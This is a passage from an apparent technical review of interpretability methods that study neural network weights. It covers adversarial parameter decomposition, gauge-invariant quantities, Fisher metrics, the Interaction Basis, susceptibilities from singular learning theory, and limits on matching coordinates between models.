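An intervention on activations lasts only while someone applies it, so making it permanent means translating it into weights. Adding the same vector at every token is equivalent to changing a bias. Makelov and colleagues show that a swap along one direction is approximately equivalent to adding a rank-one matrix, the product of a column vector and a row vector, to a weight matrix. The edited weights then act on every input, including inputs where nobody tested the direction.

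| | Activation directions | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| One input | Show how active a direction is, and allow a causal test on that input | Give no measure of what is active until the model runs |
| Unseen inputs | Support a prediction from the inputs tested so far, which may fail on different ones | Determine the output on every input, but a researcher has to run the model or understand the mechanism to predict it |
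| A lasting change | Require intervention on every run, or translation into a weight edit | Keep an edit in place, along with its side effects |

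## The case for learned directions in weight space

Because a lasting edit has to change the weights, some researchers look for mechanisms in the weights themselves, without assuming that a mechanism is a list of individual weights or neurons. All of a network's weights, written as one long vector, define a point in parameter space, which has one dimension per weight. Training moves this point until the network performs well. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue that parameter space is a natural place to look for mechanisms, since training creates them there.

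One example is a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights involved may belong to many neurons in several layers, but together they form a single vector. Changing the weights along this vector should change the output on prompts that require the fact, while subtracting the whole vector should make no difference on other prompts. A linear parameter decomposition writes the weights as a sum of such vectors, called parameter components. The network should need only a few components for each input, so that we can ablate the others without affecting the output.

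### A matrix as a sum of simple pieces

The earlier example of three features in a plane shows what such a decomposition could offer. The features have the directions v1, v2 and v3, 120 degrees apart. Suppose the next layer detects each feature with its own unit, which computes ReLU(vᵢ · h). The layer's matrix R has three rows and two columns, and we can write it as

R = e1 v1ᵀ + e2 v2ᵀ + e3 v3ᵀ,

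where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Each piece is a rank-one matrix, which reads its input along one direction (vᵢ) and writes along another (eᵢ). R has only two columns but splits into three pieces, because the features are in superposition.

When only feature 1 is present, h = v1 and Rh = (1, −1/2, −1/2), which ReLU turns into (1, 0, 0). If we remove the second piece, Rh becomes (1, 0, −1/2), and the output is still (1, 0, 0). The output also stays the same if we remove the third piece, remove both, or halve either of them, so this input needs only the first piece.

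If we permanently delete the second piece, the layer stops detecting feature 2, and its detection of features 1 and 3 doesn't change. Projecting v2 out of h, by contrast, also weakened the other two features.

In this example, each piece consists of one unit's incoming weights, so a list of neurons would have worked just as well. Parameter decomposition is meant for networks in which one mechanism involves parts of many neurons or attention heads.

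### From whole-network components to rank-one pieces

Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. They trained a set of components, each as large as the network, with three losses:

- The squared distance between the network's weights and the sum of the components makes the decomposition faithful to the weights.
- For each input, the method estimates from gradients how much every component matters, adds up only the k highest-scoring ones and compares the resulting output with the original.
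- A penalty on the singular values of each component's matrices favors components of low rank that involve few layers.

The method recovered the expected mechanisms in three toy networks. The first was the superposition model of Elhage and colleagues. The second was the 50-neuron network that seemed to compute 100 functions, where the method found one component per function. That network is a less certain test case than it first appeared because of the noisy residual connection described earlier. In the third, each function was spread over more than one layer.

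*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) gives three reasons why attribution-based parameter decomposition was impractical. First, each component takes as much memory to store as the whole network. Second, the method found the right mechanisms only within a narrow range of settings, including a good value of k, the expected number of components active on each input, which nobody knows in advance for a real network. Third, it used gradients to estimate the effect of removing a component, and these estimates are often poor.

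Their stochastic method, published in June 2025, addresses all three problems. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents u vᵀ, which take far less memory than copies of the network. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, as R does in the example above. Instead of choosing the top k by gradient, the method trains small auxiliary networks to predict each subcomponent's causal importance g on the current input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). It then multiplies the subcomponent by

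m = g + (1 − g) r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays at full strength, while one with g = 0 can end up anywhere between absent and fully present. Training penalizes high values of g and any change in the network's output, so a subcomponent should get a high g only if the output depends on it.

The stochastic method worked on all the earlier toy networks and on two harder ones that the attribution-based method could not handle. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) then extended it to small transformers. The same paper describes a related approach, local loss landscape decomposition, which looks for sparsely active directions by reconstructing gradients instead of weights.

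### Why random ablations were not enough

Random ablations can miss serious errors. Suppose a decomposition labels 100 subcomponents as unnecessary on some input. Fifty of them each add 1 to a value later in the network and the other fifty each subtract 1, so they cancel. If we multiply each by a random number between 0 and 1, the total typically shifts by about 3. If we keep all the positive ones and remove all the negative ones, it shifts by 50. Random sampling would almost never produce that combination, but someone editing the model might.

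Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when they applied the stochastic method to language models in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Some combinations of supposedly harmless ablations made the output worse than random guessing. Their new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds a second optimizer that uses gradient ascent to search for the most damaging combination. They then train the decomposition against both the ablations it finds and random ones.

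However, an unrestricted search would be too strict. In a network with superposition, many inactive mechanisms each add a little interference, which normally averages out. The search could keep all the interference of one sign and remove the rest, so that a decomposition fails even though it is good enough for practical purposes. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore prevent the search from tailoring its ablations to individual texts. In training, the ablations carry over from one batch of text to the next, and in evaluation, every text in a batch gets the same ablations.

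### Four aims and their losses

The 2026 method writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ,

where Δ is whatever the subcomponents fail to account for. The method always treats Δ as unnecessary, so ablating it should not matter either. A single auxiliary transformer predicts the importance g of every subcomponent at every token. The training loss has five terms, which serve four aims.

| Aim | Loss |
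|---|---|
| The subcomponents add up to the original weights | Average squared entry of Δ |
| Each token needs few subcomponents | Sum of g^p over subcomponents, averaged over tokens |
| Any combination of unnecessary subcomponents is removable | KL divergence from the original output under random ablations, plus the same under adversarial ablations |
| Each subcomponent is simple | Sum of g^p log₂(1 + s), where s is the subcomponent's total g^p over the batch |

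The exponent p starts at 2 because larger values make the optimization easier. It falls to 0.4 during training so that the sum comes closer to a count of the necessary subcomponents.

Subcomponents are simple in that they have rank one, but a rank-one matrix can still combine two unrelated mechanisms that are rarely active together. The logarithm in the last term favors splitting them. A subcomponent that is fully important on 8 tokens has a penalty of 8 × log₂ 9 = 25.4, while two that are each fully important on 4 tokens have a total penalty of 2 × 4 × log₂ 5 = 18.6. Without the logarithm, the penalty would be 8 in both cases. Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at this formula largely by trial and error, and say that they have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent is.

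### Results on a four-layer language model

The method was tested on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on a large text collection called The Pile. It decomposed all 24 matrices in the model's attention and feedforward layers, starting with 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use. An average token needed 205 of those 9,972, or 2.1%.

The full set of subcomponents nearly matched the original model's loss, at 2.72 compared with 2.71. Keeping only those with nonzero importance on each token raised the loss to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Adversarial ablations did more harm. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320, so ablating some combinations of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents still ruins the output.

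Bushnaq and colleagues compared their parameter decomposition with transcoders, which learn to predict a feedforward layer's output from its input using sparse features. Per-layer transcoders imitate one layer each, while the features of cross-layer transcoders contribute to several. The decomposition had a lower loss for the same number of active units than transcoders trained in the usual way, to match the outputs of individual layers. This advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the transcoders to match the model's final output, as the decomposition does. The best transcoders raised the loss by 0.18 when each received the original model's activations, as it had in training. When each received the imperfect output of the transcoders before it, the increase was between 2.9 and 3.5. The decomposition's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every condition.

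Transcoders also tend to split features, often replacing a general feature with several narrow ones when they have room for more. The decomposition did this much less. It always used 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents, even as the number available varied from half to four times the standard. Of the features in a small per-layer transcoder, 57% had more than one match in a transcoder eight times as large. In the same comparison between decompositions, only 2.7% of subcomponents had more than one match.

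The ablation requirement explains the difference, because any component that counts as removable on an input must also be harmless when left in. Suppose a decomposition replaced one mechanism with ten near-copies and labeled a different copy as necessary on each tenth of the inputs. On any input, the other nine would count as removable, but leaving them in would make the mechanism's output about ten times too strong.

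Agreement between training runs was weaker. Bushnaq and colleagues reran each method with different random seeds and matched each vector to the one in another run with the highest cosine similarity. The table shows the average similarities.

| Vectors compared | Average best cosine |
|---|---|
| Subcomponents, write vectors u | 0.48 |
| Subcomponents, read vectors v | 0.52 |
| Subcomponents, whole matrices u vᵀ | 0.28 |
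| Untrained subcomponents, whole matrices | 0.01 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the model's output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on the model's output | 0.35 |
| Per-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.61 |

The similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write vectors, so whole subcomponents match less well than either vector does. A similarity of 0.28 is low for anyone who wants to edit a particular subcomponent, because it means that a typical subcomponent has no close counterpart in another run.

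### Attention across several heads

Researchers often attribute an attention pattern to a particular head. In the four-layer model, which has six heads per layer, one head in the second layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so researchers would normally call it a "previous token head". In the decomposition, however, this behavior comes from one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent that both span several heads and are necessary on nearly every token. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference.

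A more specialized query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It interacts with two key subcomponents, one for "it" and one mainly for "there". These interactions direct attention from the verb back to "it" or "there" in phrases such as "it is" and "there seems". Most of the interaction happens in one attention head, and a smaller part happens in another.

The researchers also traced how the model completes "The princess lost" with "her", which it gives a probability of 0.586. With all other subcomponents turned off, six subcomponents gave "her" a probability of 0.895. But when the researchers used an adversarial search to choose which of the others to leave on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A circuit of 150 subcomponents withstood the search much better, though the probability still fell to 0.443. The six-part circuit is easier to read, but it omits the parts that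 suppress other predictions.

### Editing one subcomponent by hand

To test whether the decomposition supports edits, Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model turn every emoticon into a surprised face, such as ":o". Colons have many other uses, so the edit had to target emoticons specifically. They found six subcomponents in the third layer's outgoing feedforward weights that were active mainly on the first character of an emoticon, and edited one of them. They kept its read vector and replaced its write vector with the direction that raises the model's score for "o".

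The hand edit raised the probability of "o" where intended. Its side effects were measured by the KL divergence between the original and edited models, on the 20 tokens either side of an emoticon and on text in general. For comparison, LoRA adapters were trained on the same matrix to predict "o" while leaving other predictions alone. Near emoticons, an adapter trained on 10 examples had a better trade-off between raising "o" and limiting side effects than the hand edit, but it had a worse one on general text. An adapter trained on 947 examples had a better trade-off than the hand edit on both.

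The hand edit needed no training examples, which could be useful when labeled data are scarce. However, the researchers chose this task because the model had a few subcomponents that dealt almost exclusively with emoticons. They also measured success only on tokens where the edited subcomponent was active, so the result does not show how the edit affects emoticons that depend on the other five subcomponents.

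### Which losses depend on the gauge

Parameter decomposition avoids treating single weights as mechanisms, but some of its losses still measure distances between weights. The following argument about how those losses behave under the symmetries described earlier is an inference from the published formulas, not a result that the papers report.

Suppose a symmetry replaces a weight matrix W with A W B⁻¹, where A and B are invertible. Transforming each subcomponent u vᵀ in the same way gives A u vᵀ B⁻¹, which still has rank one, and the transformed subcomponents add up to the new matrix. If we ablate the same subcomponents in both models, we get W′ in the original and A W′ B⁻¹ in the transformed one. The architecture's symmetries hold for any weights, so the two ablated models have identical outputs. The KL terms are therefore the same for both models. The importance penalties are also the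 same, provided each subcomponent keeps its value of g.

The penalty on Δ, by contrast, can change when the weights are rescaled in a way that leaves the network's output the same. Suppose the subcomponents miss one incoming weight of a ReLU neuron by 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the squared error. If we multiply the neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the same miss becomes 1 and adds 1 to the squared error, although its effect on the output has not changed. The four-layer model uses GELU, which doesn't allow this rescaling, but changes of basis between the value and output matrices have a similar effect.

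| Loss term | Relabeling, sign flips and rotations | Rescaling and other changes of basis |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence under random or adversarial ablations | Same | Same |
| Penalties on importance and its frequency | Same | Same |
| Squared size of Δ (2026 method) | Same | Different |
| Squared distance to the original weights (2025 methods) | Same | Different |
| Singular-value penalty (attribution-based method) | Same | Different |

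If Δ is exactly zero, its penalty is zero in every gauge. In the published decomposition, Δ was very small, so the penalty's dependence on the gauge probably had little effect on the final result.

Training could still lead to different decompositions in different gauges. Bushnaq and colleagues train the subcomponents with AdamW, whose updates, like Adam's, depend on the basis. The auxiliary transformer also takes as input the model's hidden activations, which change with the gauge. It normalizes each activation vector first, so its input layer can compensate exactly for a rotation but not for every rescaling.

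The same reasoning applies to some of the evidence about attention. Part of the argument that subcomponents extend across heads is that their weights are substantial in several heads, but the sizes of these weights depend on the gauge. Bushnaq and colleagues treat them as weak evidence. The ablation results do not have this problem.

### Cost and scale

Decomposing a model takes a lot of compute and tuning. Judging by its published dimensions, the auxiliary transformer that predicts importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model. Training ran for 400,000 steps on about 13 billion tokens, with extra passes through the model at each step to search for damaging ablations. Bushnaq and colleagues list six settings that usually need adjusting for a new model, and say that the two learning rates and the weight of the importance penalty need the most work.

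One response is to decompose only what matters for a chosen task. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, train on two streams of text. On the target text, the subcomponents alone have to reproduce the model's output. On ordinary text, Δ stays fully switched on, so it can absorb every mechanism that the target doesn't need. For CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages, this produced 1,638 subcomponents and took about 7% of the computation needed to decompose the same four-layer model fully. A model made of these subcomponents alone behaved much like the original on CSS and failed on everything else. But many of them were also active on other text, so deleting all 1,638 would not have affected CSS alone.

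Vigouroux and Sharkey made more precise edits in a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. The model had memorized two conventional lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Removing the subcomponents specific to these lines stopped it from completing either one, while the KL divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. When they exchanged the write vectors within two pairs of subcomponents, the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". Other predictions hardly changed, including "np" and "pd" in unrelated contexts. The subcomponents had not been trained for such exchanges, so the success of these edits is good evidence that they had captured how the model makes the two completions. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that short memorized phrases are easier targets than knowledge about the world.

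A harder test is whether the adversarial method works on larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied it to one matrix from each of GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. A judge model saw four texts on which one component was active and a fifth on which a different component was active, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would score 20%. The judge scored 37% on GPT-2's components, but only 20% on Gemma's and 22% on Qwen's.

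Cao and colleagues also edited the models by removing the components that seemed to affect a chosen feature most, then measured how concentrated the change was on that feature. In all three models, it was no more concentrated than when they removed the same number of random components.

Cao and colleagues argue that the weights alone allow too many decompositions. In their method, each component switches on and off with a sparse activation feature, and the components must reproduce the output of the matrix under study rather than the model's final output. With this method, the judge scored 62% on Gemma and 57% on Qwen, and edits were 2.7 times as concentrated as random ones on Gemma and 6.7 times on Qwen. Even on Qwen, though, edits changed the target feature only 0.053 times as much as they changed other features. The method also reintroduces some gauge dependence, because it measures squared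 distances between activations, which change with the basis inside an attention head.

This comparison is limited because Cao and colleagues trained the adversarial baseline themselves, on single matrices, and the method is so sensitive to its settings that it might do better with more tuning. They also judged the edits by the features of a sparse autoencoder, which may favor a method built around similar features. Still, nobody has shown that the adversarial method gives useful components in a model with billions of parameters. Other ways of decomposing weights have been tested on models of that size. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) reports results on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, using units with only a few incoming and outgoing connections.

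### Whether there is one right decomposition

All these methods assume that a network consists of parts that it uses on only some inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues take this for granted, and point out that a network without such parts could not be decomposed into separate functional units. They are less sure that only one set of parts is correct. Because their training runs agree so little, they think a network may have a space of equally good decompositions.

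This could happen, for example, when mechanisms are redundant. Suppose a model has two mechanisms for the same behavior, A and B, and either is enough by itself. A decomposition can label A as necessary and B as removable, since removing B changes nothing while A is present, or it can do the reverse. Either choice satisfies the ablation requirement and has a lower importance penalty than labeling both as necessary. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that a decomposition may miss mechanisms in this way, and that the risk may be greater in their targeted version, where B can disappear into Δ. If someone then deleted A to remove a dangerous capability, B would still provide it.

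## The case for quantities that no rewriting changes

Parameter decomposition avoids naming single weights, but it still measures some errors in whatever gauge the model happens to have. On a stricter view, a description of the model should use only invariants, which are quantities that don't depend on the gauge. François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, take this idea from physics, where theorists can replace fields that depend on an arbitrary frame of reference with frame-independent relations between them. Their paper works out the mathematics for attention layers and reports no experiments.

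### Three ways to handle the freedom

The earlier one-neuron network, y = 3 ReLU(2x), can be rewritten as y = 0.3 ReLU(20x). Researchers can handle this freedom in three ways. They can compute an invariant, here the product 2 × 3 = 6, and discard the separate weights. They can fix a standard gauge, a rule that picks one representative from each set of equivalent weights. For example, rescaling the neuron until its two weights are equal gives √6, or about 2.45, for each, whichever version we start from. Or they can keep the weights 2 and 3 together with a translation rule that anyone who multiplies one weight by a positive number c must divide the other by c.

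Sweeney's relabeling tests use a separate translation rule for each kind of object. When a relabeling flips the sign of a residual coordinate, the running average of gradients that Adam stores for the matching weights also flips sign, but the average of squared gradients does not. If the relabeling is unknown, one can try to recover it by recording activations in both models and pairing the coordinates that correlate most strongly. In models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with a known relabeling, Sweeney recovered every coordinate by comparing the absolute values of the correlations. Comparing signed correlations recovered only about half, because a flipped coordinate has a strong negative correlation with its true partner.

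### Invariant products of weights

In an attention head, the changes of basis described earlier cancel in the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O, but not in the separate matrices. Write diag(a, b) for the 2 × 2 matrix with a and b on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and suppose

W_Q = diag(2, 1), W_K = diag(3, 1), W_Q W_Kᵀ = diag(6, 1).

Changing the basis with g = diag(2, 1/4) turns the query matrix into W_Q g⁻¹ = diag(1, 4) and the key matrix into W_K gᵀ = diag(6, 1/4), but their product is still diag(6, 1).

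The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along certain perpendicular directions. The singular values of W_Q change from 2 and 1 to 1 and 4, so the first dimension looks stronger in one gauge and the second in the other, while the product keeps singular values of 6 and 1 in both. Without rotary encoding, a suitable g can give a full-rank W_Q any positive singular values, so "the strongest direction of the query matrix" is not a property of the function. An edit such as removing the largest singular component of the product has the same effect in every gauge.

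In real models, reordering or rotating the residual stream changes the entries of the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, but its singular values stay the same if we first multiply the normalization gains into the weights. With rotary encoding, the score depends on W_Q R W_Kᵀ, which is a different matrix for every distance between tokens. Each pair of query-key coordinates contributes two invariant matrices, one multiplied by the cosine of the rotation angle and one by the sine, so the 32 pairs in a 64-dimensional head give 64 matrices instead of a single product.

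For ReLU layers, the corresponding invariants are products of weights along paths. Suppose a path runs from an input through two neurons to the output, with weights 2, 3 and 5. If we rescale the first neuron by multiplying its incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10, the weights on the path become 20, 0.3 and 5, and their product is still 30. The two factors always cancel because every path that enters a neuron also leaves it.

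Path products do not determine the function by themselves. The networks y = ReLU(x) and y = −ReLU(−x) both have a path product of 1, but on the input x = 1 the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. We also need the signs of the incoming weights, which positive rescaling does not change.

The table shows how large these invariants are for residual vectors of length 768, heads of dimension 64 and a ReLU layer with 3,072 neurons, ignoring biases.

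| Part | Stored weights | Numbers in the invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys of one head (no rotary encoding) | 98,304 | 589,824 |
| Values and outputs of one head | 98,304 | 589,824 |
| One ReLU layer, all paths | 4,718,592 | 1,811,939,328 |

Most of these numbers are redundant. A head's product has rank at most 64, so only 94,208 of its entries can vary independently. Almost every entry is also usually nonzero, so the product doesn't give researchers a short list of responsible weights.

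We can compress the product into its singular values and directions, which fixes a standard gauge, but that gauge can be unstable. The matrix diag(1.01, 0.99) has its singular directions along the axes. Changing each entry by 0.01 can produce a matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 0.01 elsewhere, which has the same singular values but singular directions at 45 degrees to the axes. When two singular values are close, a tiny change to the model can therefore give the standard coordinates quite different meanings.

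### Measuring changes in the function

Another approach keeps the weights but measures distances between them by how much the model's output changes. If a small step δ in weight space changes the model's predicted probabilities, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions, averaged over inputs, is approximately

½ δᵀ F δ.

The Fisher information matrix F defines the Fisher metric, a way of measuring lengths in weight space. A small step along a continuous symmetry has length zero because it doesn't change the predictions.

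In the one-neuron network, take the input x = 1 and treat the output as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1. At the weights (2, 3), the output's gradient is (3, 2), and F has the rows (9, 6) and (6, 4). The direction that increases the first weight and decreases the second in proportion is (2, −3). Multiplying F by this vector gives 9 × 2 − 6 × 3 = 0 and 6 × 2 − 4 × 3 = 0, as expected.

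Researchers often use the diagonal entries of F to score single weights, but these entries depend on the gauge. They are 9 and 4 for the weights (2, 3), and 0.09 and 400 for the equivalent weights (20, 0.3). Ordinary gradient descent also depends on the gauge. With equal learning rates, one small step changes the output about 31 times as much in the second gauge as in the first.

The natural gradient corrects for this by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of F, but F has no inverse if some directions have length zero. Wang and Wang therefore work in the quotient space, where a single point stands for all the weight settings that a symmetry connects. For the neuron with positive weights, each point of the quotient is the product of the two weights. They split a step in the original space into a part along the symmetry, which they ignore, and a perpendicular part, whose length the Fisher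 metric can measure. In the example, the natural gradient changes the output by the same amount in both gauges.

The quotient removes the redundancy from the geometry, but a computer still has to store a particular set of weights. Wang and Wang show that updates that trace a closed loop in the quotient generally do not return the model to its starting weights. The model then computes its original function with different weights, so a list of coordinates made before the updates no longer fits it.

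### The Interaction Basis

The symmetries considered so far hold for every input. A network can have further freedom on the inputs it actually receives, and Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, suspected that this freedom hides the structure of a computation. They identified three sources of such degeneracy:

- Activations can depend on one another. If a third neuron's activation is always the sum of the first two, a unit that reads them with weights (1, 2, 3) behaves exactly like one with weights (4, 5, 0).
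- Gradients can depend on one another. If two linear units affect the output only through their sum, we can add anything to the first unit's incoming weights and subtract it from the second's.
- ReLU neurons can fire on exactly the same inputs. The nonlinearity then treats them alike, so we can replace one neuron's activation with the sum of the two and let the next layer undo the change.

The Interaction Basis is a standard gauge that removes the first two. Researchers construct it by collecting a layer's activations on a dataset, dropping directions that never vary and rescaling the others to have equal variance. They then collect the gradients of the output with respect to these coordinates, rotate the axes toward the directions with the most influence, drop directions with none and scale the rest by their influence. The procedure gives the same coordinates, apart from flipped axes, even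 if someone has multiplied the activations by an invertible matrix and compensated in the next layer. This does not hold when several directions have exactly equal influence, because their axes are then not uniquely determined.

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024), a companion study, tested a version that measures influence on the next layer instead of the final output. It compared this basis with principal component analysis (PCA), which chooses axes by variance alone. In five small transformers trained on addition modulo 113, PCA kept about 14 directions in the middle layer that seemed to have no influence on the output, while the new basis kept 3. But its directions were no more likely than PCA's to represent a single frequency, the natural unit of the algorithm these models learn.

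The results were better on small image classifiers. The new basis always needed fewer interactions between layers to preserve accuracy, and it isolated the distinction between animals and vehicles in one direction per layer. When the researchers set that direction to its average value for the correct category, overall accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This supports their interpretation of the direction, although the intervention also gives the network part of the right answer.

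On language models the method largely failed. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but a random sample of the others was hard to interpret. Removing 80–95% of the interactions raised the loss by less than 0.1, but PCA did almost as well. Apollo Research's accompanying post, *The Local Interaction Basis*, describes the work as "mostly a negative result".

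A later comment on the post attributed the problem to superposition, and the earlier triangle of three features shows why this is plausible. Suppose the three features are equally common, occur one at a time, and each has its own ReLU detector. The activations and gradients then vary equally in every direction of the plane, so the Interaction Basis has no preferred pair of axes, and no pair can separate three features. Bushnaq and Braun, who worked on both 2024 papers, later developed parameter decomposition, which allows more components than dimensions.

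### Counting the directions that matter

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, measures degeneracy with a single number, the local learning coefficient λ. Near a trained model, the weight settings with loss within ε of the model's own form a region whose volume shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε shrinks.

With one weight w and a loss of w², the region runs from −√ε to √ε. Its length is 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. Adding a weight that doesn't affect the loss leaves λ at 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4, because the loss constrains the weight less tightly. If a model has N weights and its loss rises quadratically in every direction from its minimum, λ = N/2, so Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues treat 2λ as an effective parameter count. The one-neuron network has two weights, but its loss depends only on their product, so λ is 1/2 and the effective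 count is one.

Stretching weight space by a fixed factor multiplies all these volumes by the same number and leaves the exponent unchanged. Any smooth invertible change of coordinates also preserves the exponent, so the learning coefficient is invariant. According to *Patterning* (2026), it also determines which of several solutions with equal loss Bayesian inference favors. However, a single learning coefficient for the whole network cannot show where in the network a behavior is located.

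In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) vary the weights of one component at a time, such as an attention head, and examine how the result responds to a change in the data. They estimate this response, called a susceptibility, by sampling many weight settings close to the trained ones, favoring those with low loss. If the changes to a head that raise the overall loss also tend to make a particular next token less likely, the head probably helps to predict that token, and the susceptibility is negative after they subtract the head's average. If those changes make the token more likely, the head probably works against it, and the susceptibility is positive.

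Baker and colleagues applied the method to an attention-only model with two layers, 16 heads and 3 million parameters. PCA on a table of susceptibilities, with heads against tokens in context, separated the heads known to perform induction, which means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, from heads that handle common short phrases. But one pattern accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. Susceptibilities also had very little correlation with the change in a token's loss after ablation. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that susceptibilities contain new information, but it also means that a large susceptibility is a poor guide to what removing the head would do.

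*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped the same kind of model using the 16 susceptibilities of each token in context. Tokens on the map can be colored by pattern, such as the start of a word. As *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) notes, this early work established the method only for very small models. Researchers have since applied related measurements to models with up to 9 billion parameters.

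Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that the usual sampling moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its own magnitude and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the trained model. When the sampling was restricted enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected almost nothing but the restriction. Ji and colleagues therefore measured the geometry within a region where predictions stay the same, and compared it with a bracket-matching circuit they had identified separately by intervention.

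They did this for all 144 attention heads and feedforward layers at 154 points in training. When the total Fisher information of a component changed, its causal effect tended to change too, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. But much of this agreement came from a trend that the whole model shared, which makes it weaker evidence about any one component.

The estimates also lose some of the theory's invariance. Baker and colleagues keep their samples close to the trained weights by penalizing ordinary squared distance, which changes when the weights are rescaled. Ji and colleagues measure each weight relative to the typical size of its matrix. This cancels a uniform rescaling of the matrix, but not a change of basis that stretches some of a head's dimensions more than others.

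### Why functions alone cannot match coordinates

An invariant description might seem to offer a way to compare two models without worrying about coordinates. In June 2026, Sweeney proved a limit on this. Suppose we want a rule A that takes two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂, and returns the transformation that lines up their coordinates. We might ask for two properties, where H is any symmetry of the second model:

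- The rule depends only on the functions, so rewriting the second model makes no difference: A(θ₁, θ₂H) = A(θ₁, θ₂).
- The rule tracks coordinates correctly, so it undoes the rewriting: A(θ₁, θ₂H) = H⁻¹ A(θ₁, θ₂).

Together, the two properties give A(θ₁, θ₂) = H⁻¹ A(θ₁, θ₂). Multiplying both sides on the right by the inverse of A(θ₁, θ₂) leaves H⁻¹ = 1, the transformation that does nothing. So no rule can have both properties if the model has any nontrivial symmetry.

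Two neurons are enough to show the contradiction. Suppose the rule matches neuron 1 of the first model to neuron 1 of the second. Swapping the second model's neurons doesn't change its function, so a rule that depends only on the models' functions must still match neuron 1 to neuron 1. But the neuron it originally matched in the second model is now neuron 2.

The proof rules out matching coordinates using only input-output behavior. Matching can still work with other information. Sweeney's own method compares hidden activations, which contain information that the outputs do not, and two models fine-tuned from the same base can inherit a common set of coordinates. The proof also doesn't rule out using a standard gauge, because the procedure that brings a model into that gauge uses the model's weights.

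### When any encoding counts as equivalent

A transformer has a limited set of symmetries, and most are linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that some claims about mechanisms become empty if we go further and treat a mechanism as the same under any invertible recoding of the hidden states, however complicated.

Under causal abstraction, a network counts as implementing an algorithm if a map links the network's hidden states to the algorithm's variables and interventions on either have matching effects. Distributed alignment search usually limits this map to a rotation. Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a limit, any network that solves a task counts as implementing any algorithm for that task. The proof also assumes that the inputs are countable, every layer keeps different inputs distinct, every layer can produce every output,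 and the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.

If a hidden state preserves the whole input, the map can identify that input, assign the values that the algorithm would have computed, and, after an intervention, choose a hidden state that leads to the required answer. Building such a map would require perfect knowledge of the network, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data.

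But their experiments show that learning such a map can be easy. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" (the right answer is "Juana"). With a flexible nonlinear map, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on Pythia models with random, untrained weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, the most flexible map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, while rotations came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. A successful match with a flexible map is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned the algorithm.

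A description isn't better just because it stays true under more rewritings. "This network implements the algorithm under some recoding" stays true under every invertible recoding because it is true of almost every network. This objection does not apply to invariants of the actual symmetries, such as W_Q W_Kᵀ, which differ between networks that compute different things.

The theorem does not apply if the maps are restricted to linear ones. In support of this restriction, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly, although Sutter and colleagues cite several studies as strong evidence that networks do encode some concepts that way. Linear maps can still mislead if they are more expressive than rotations. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that such maps can imitate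 the expected variable by connecting unrelated features, for instance by making a subject's gender control whether the verb is singular or plural. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even if a network and an algorithm agree exactly under every matching intervention, this does not establish where in the network each variable is represented, which requires also assigning particular parts of the network to particular variables.

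## Does finding the location help to change the behavior?

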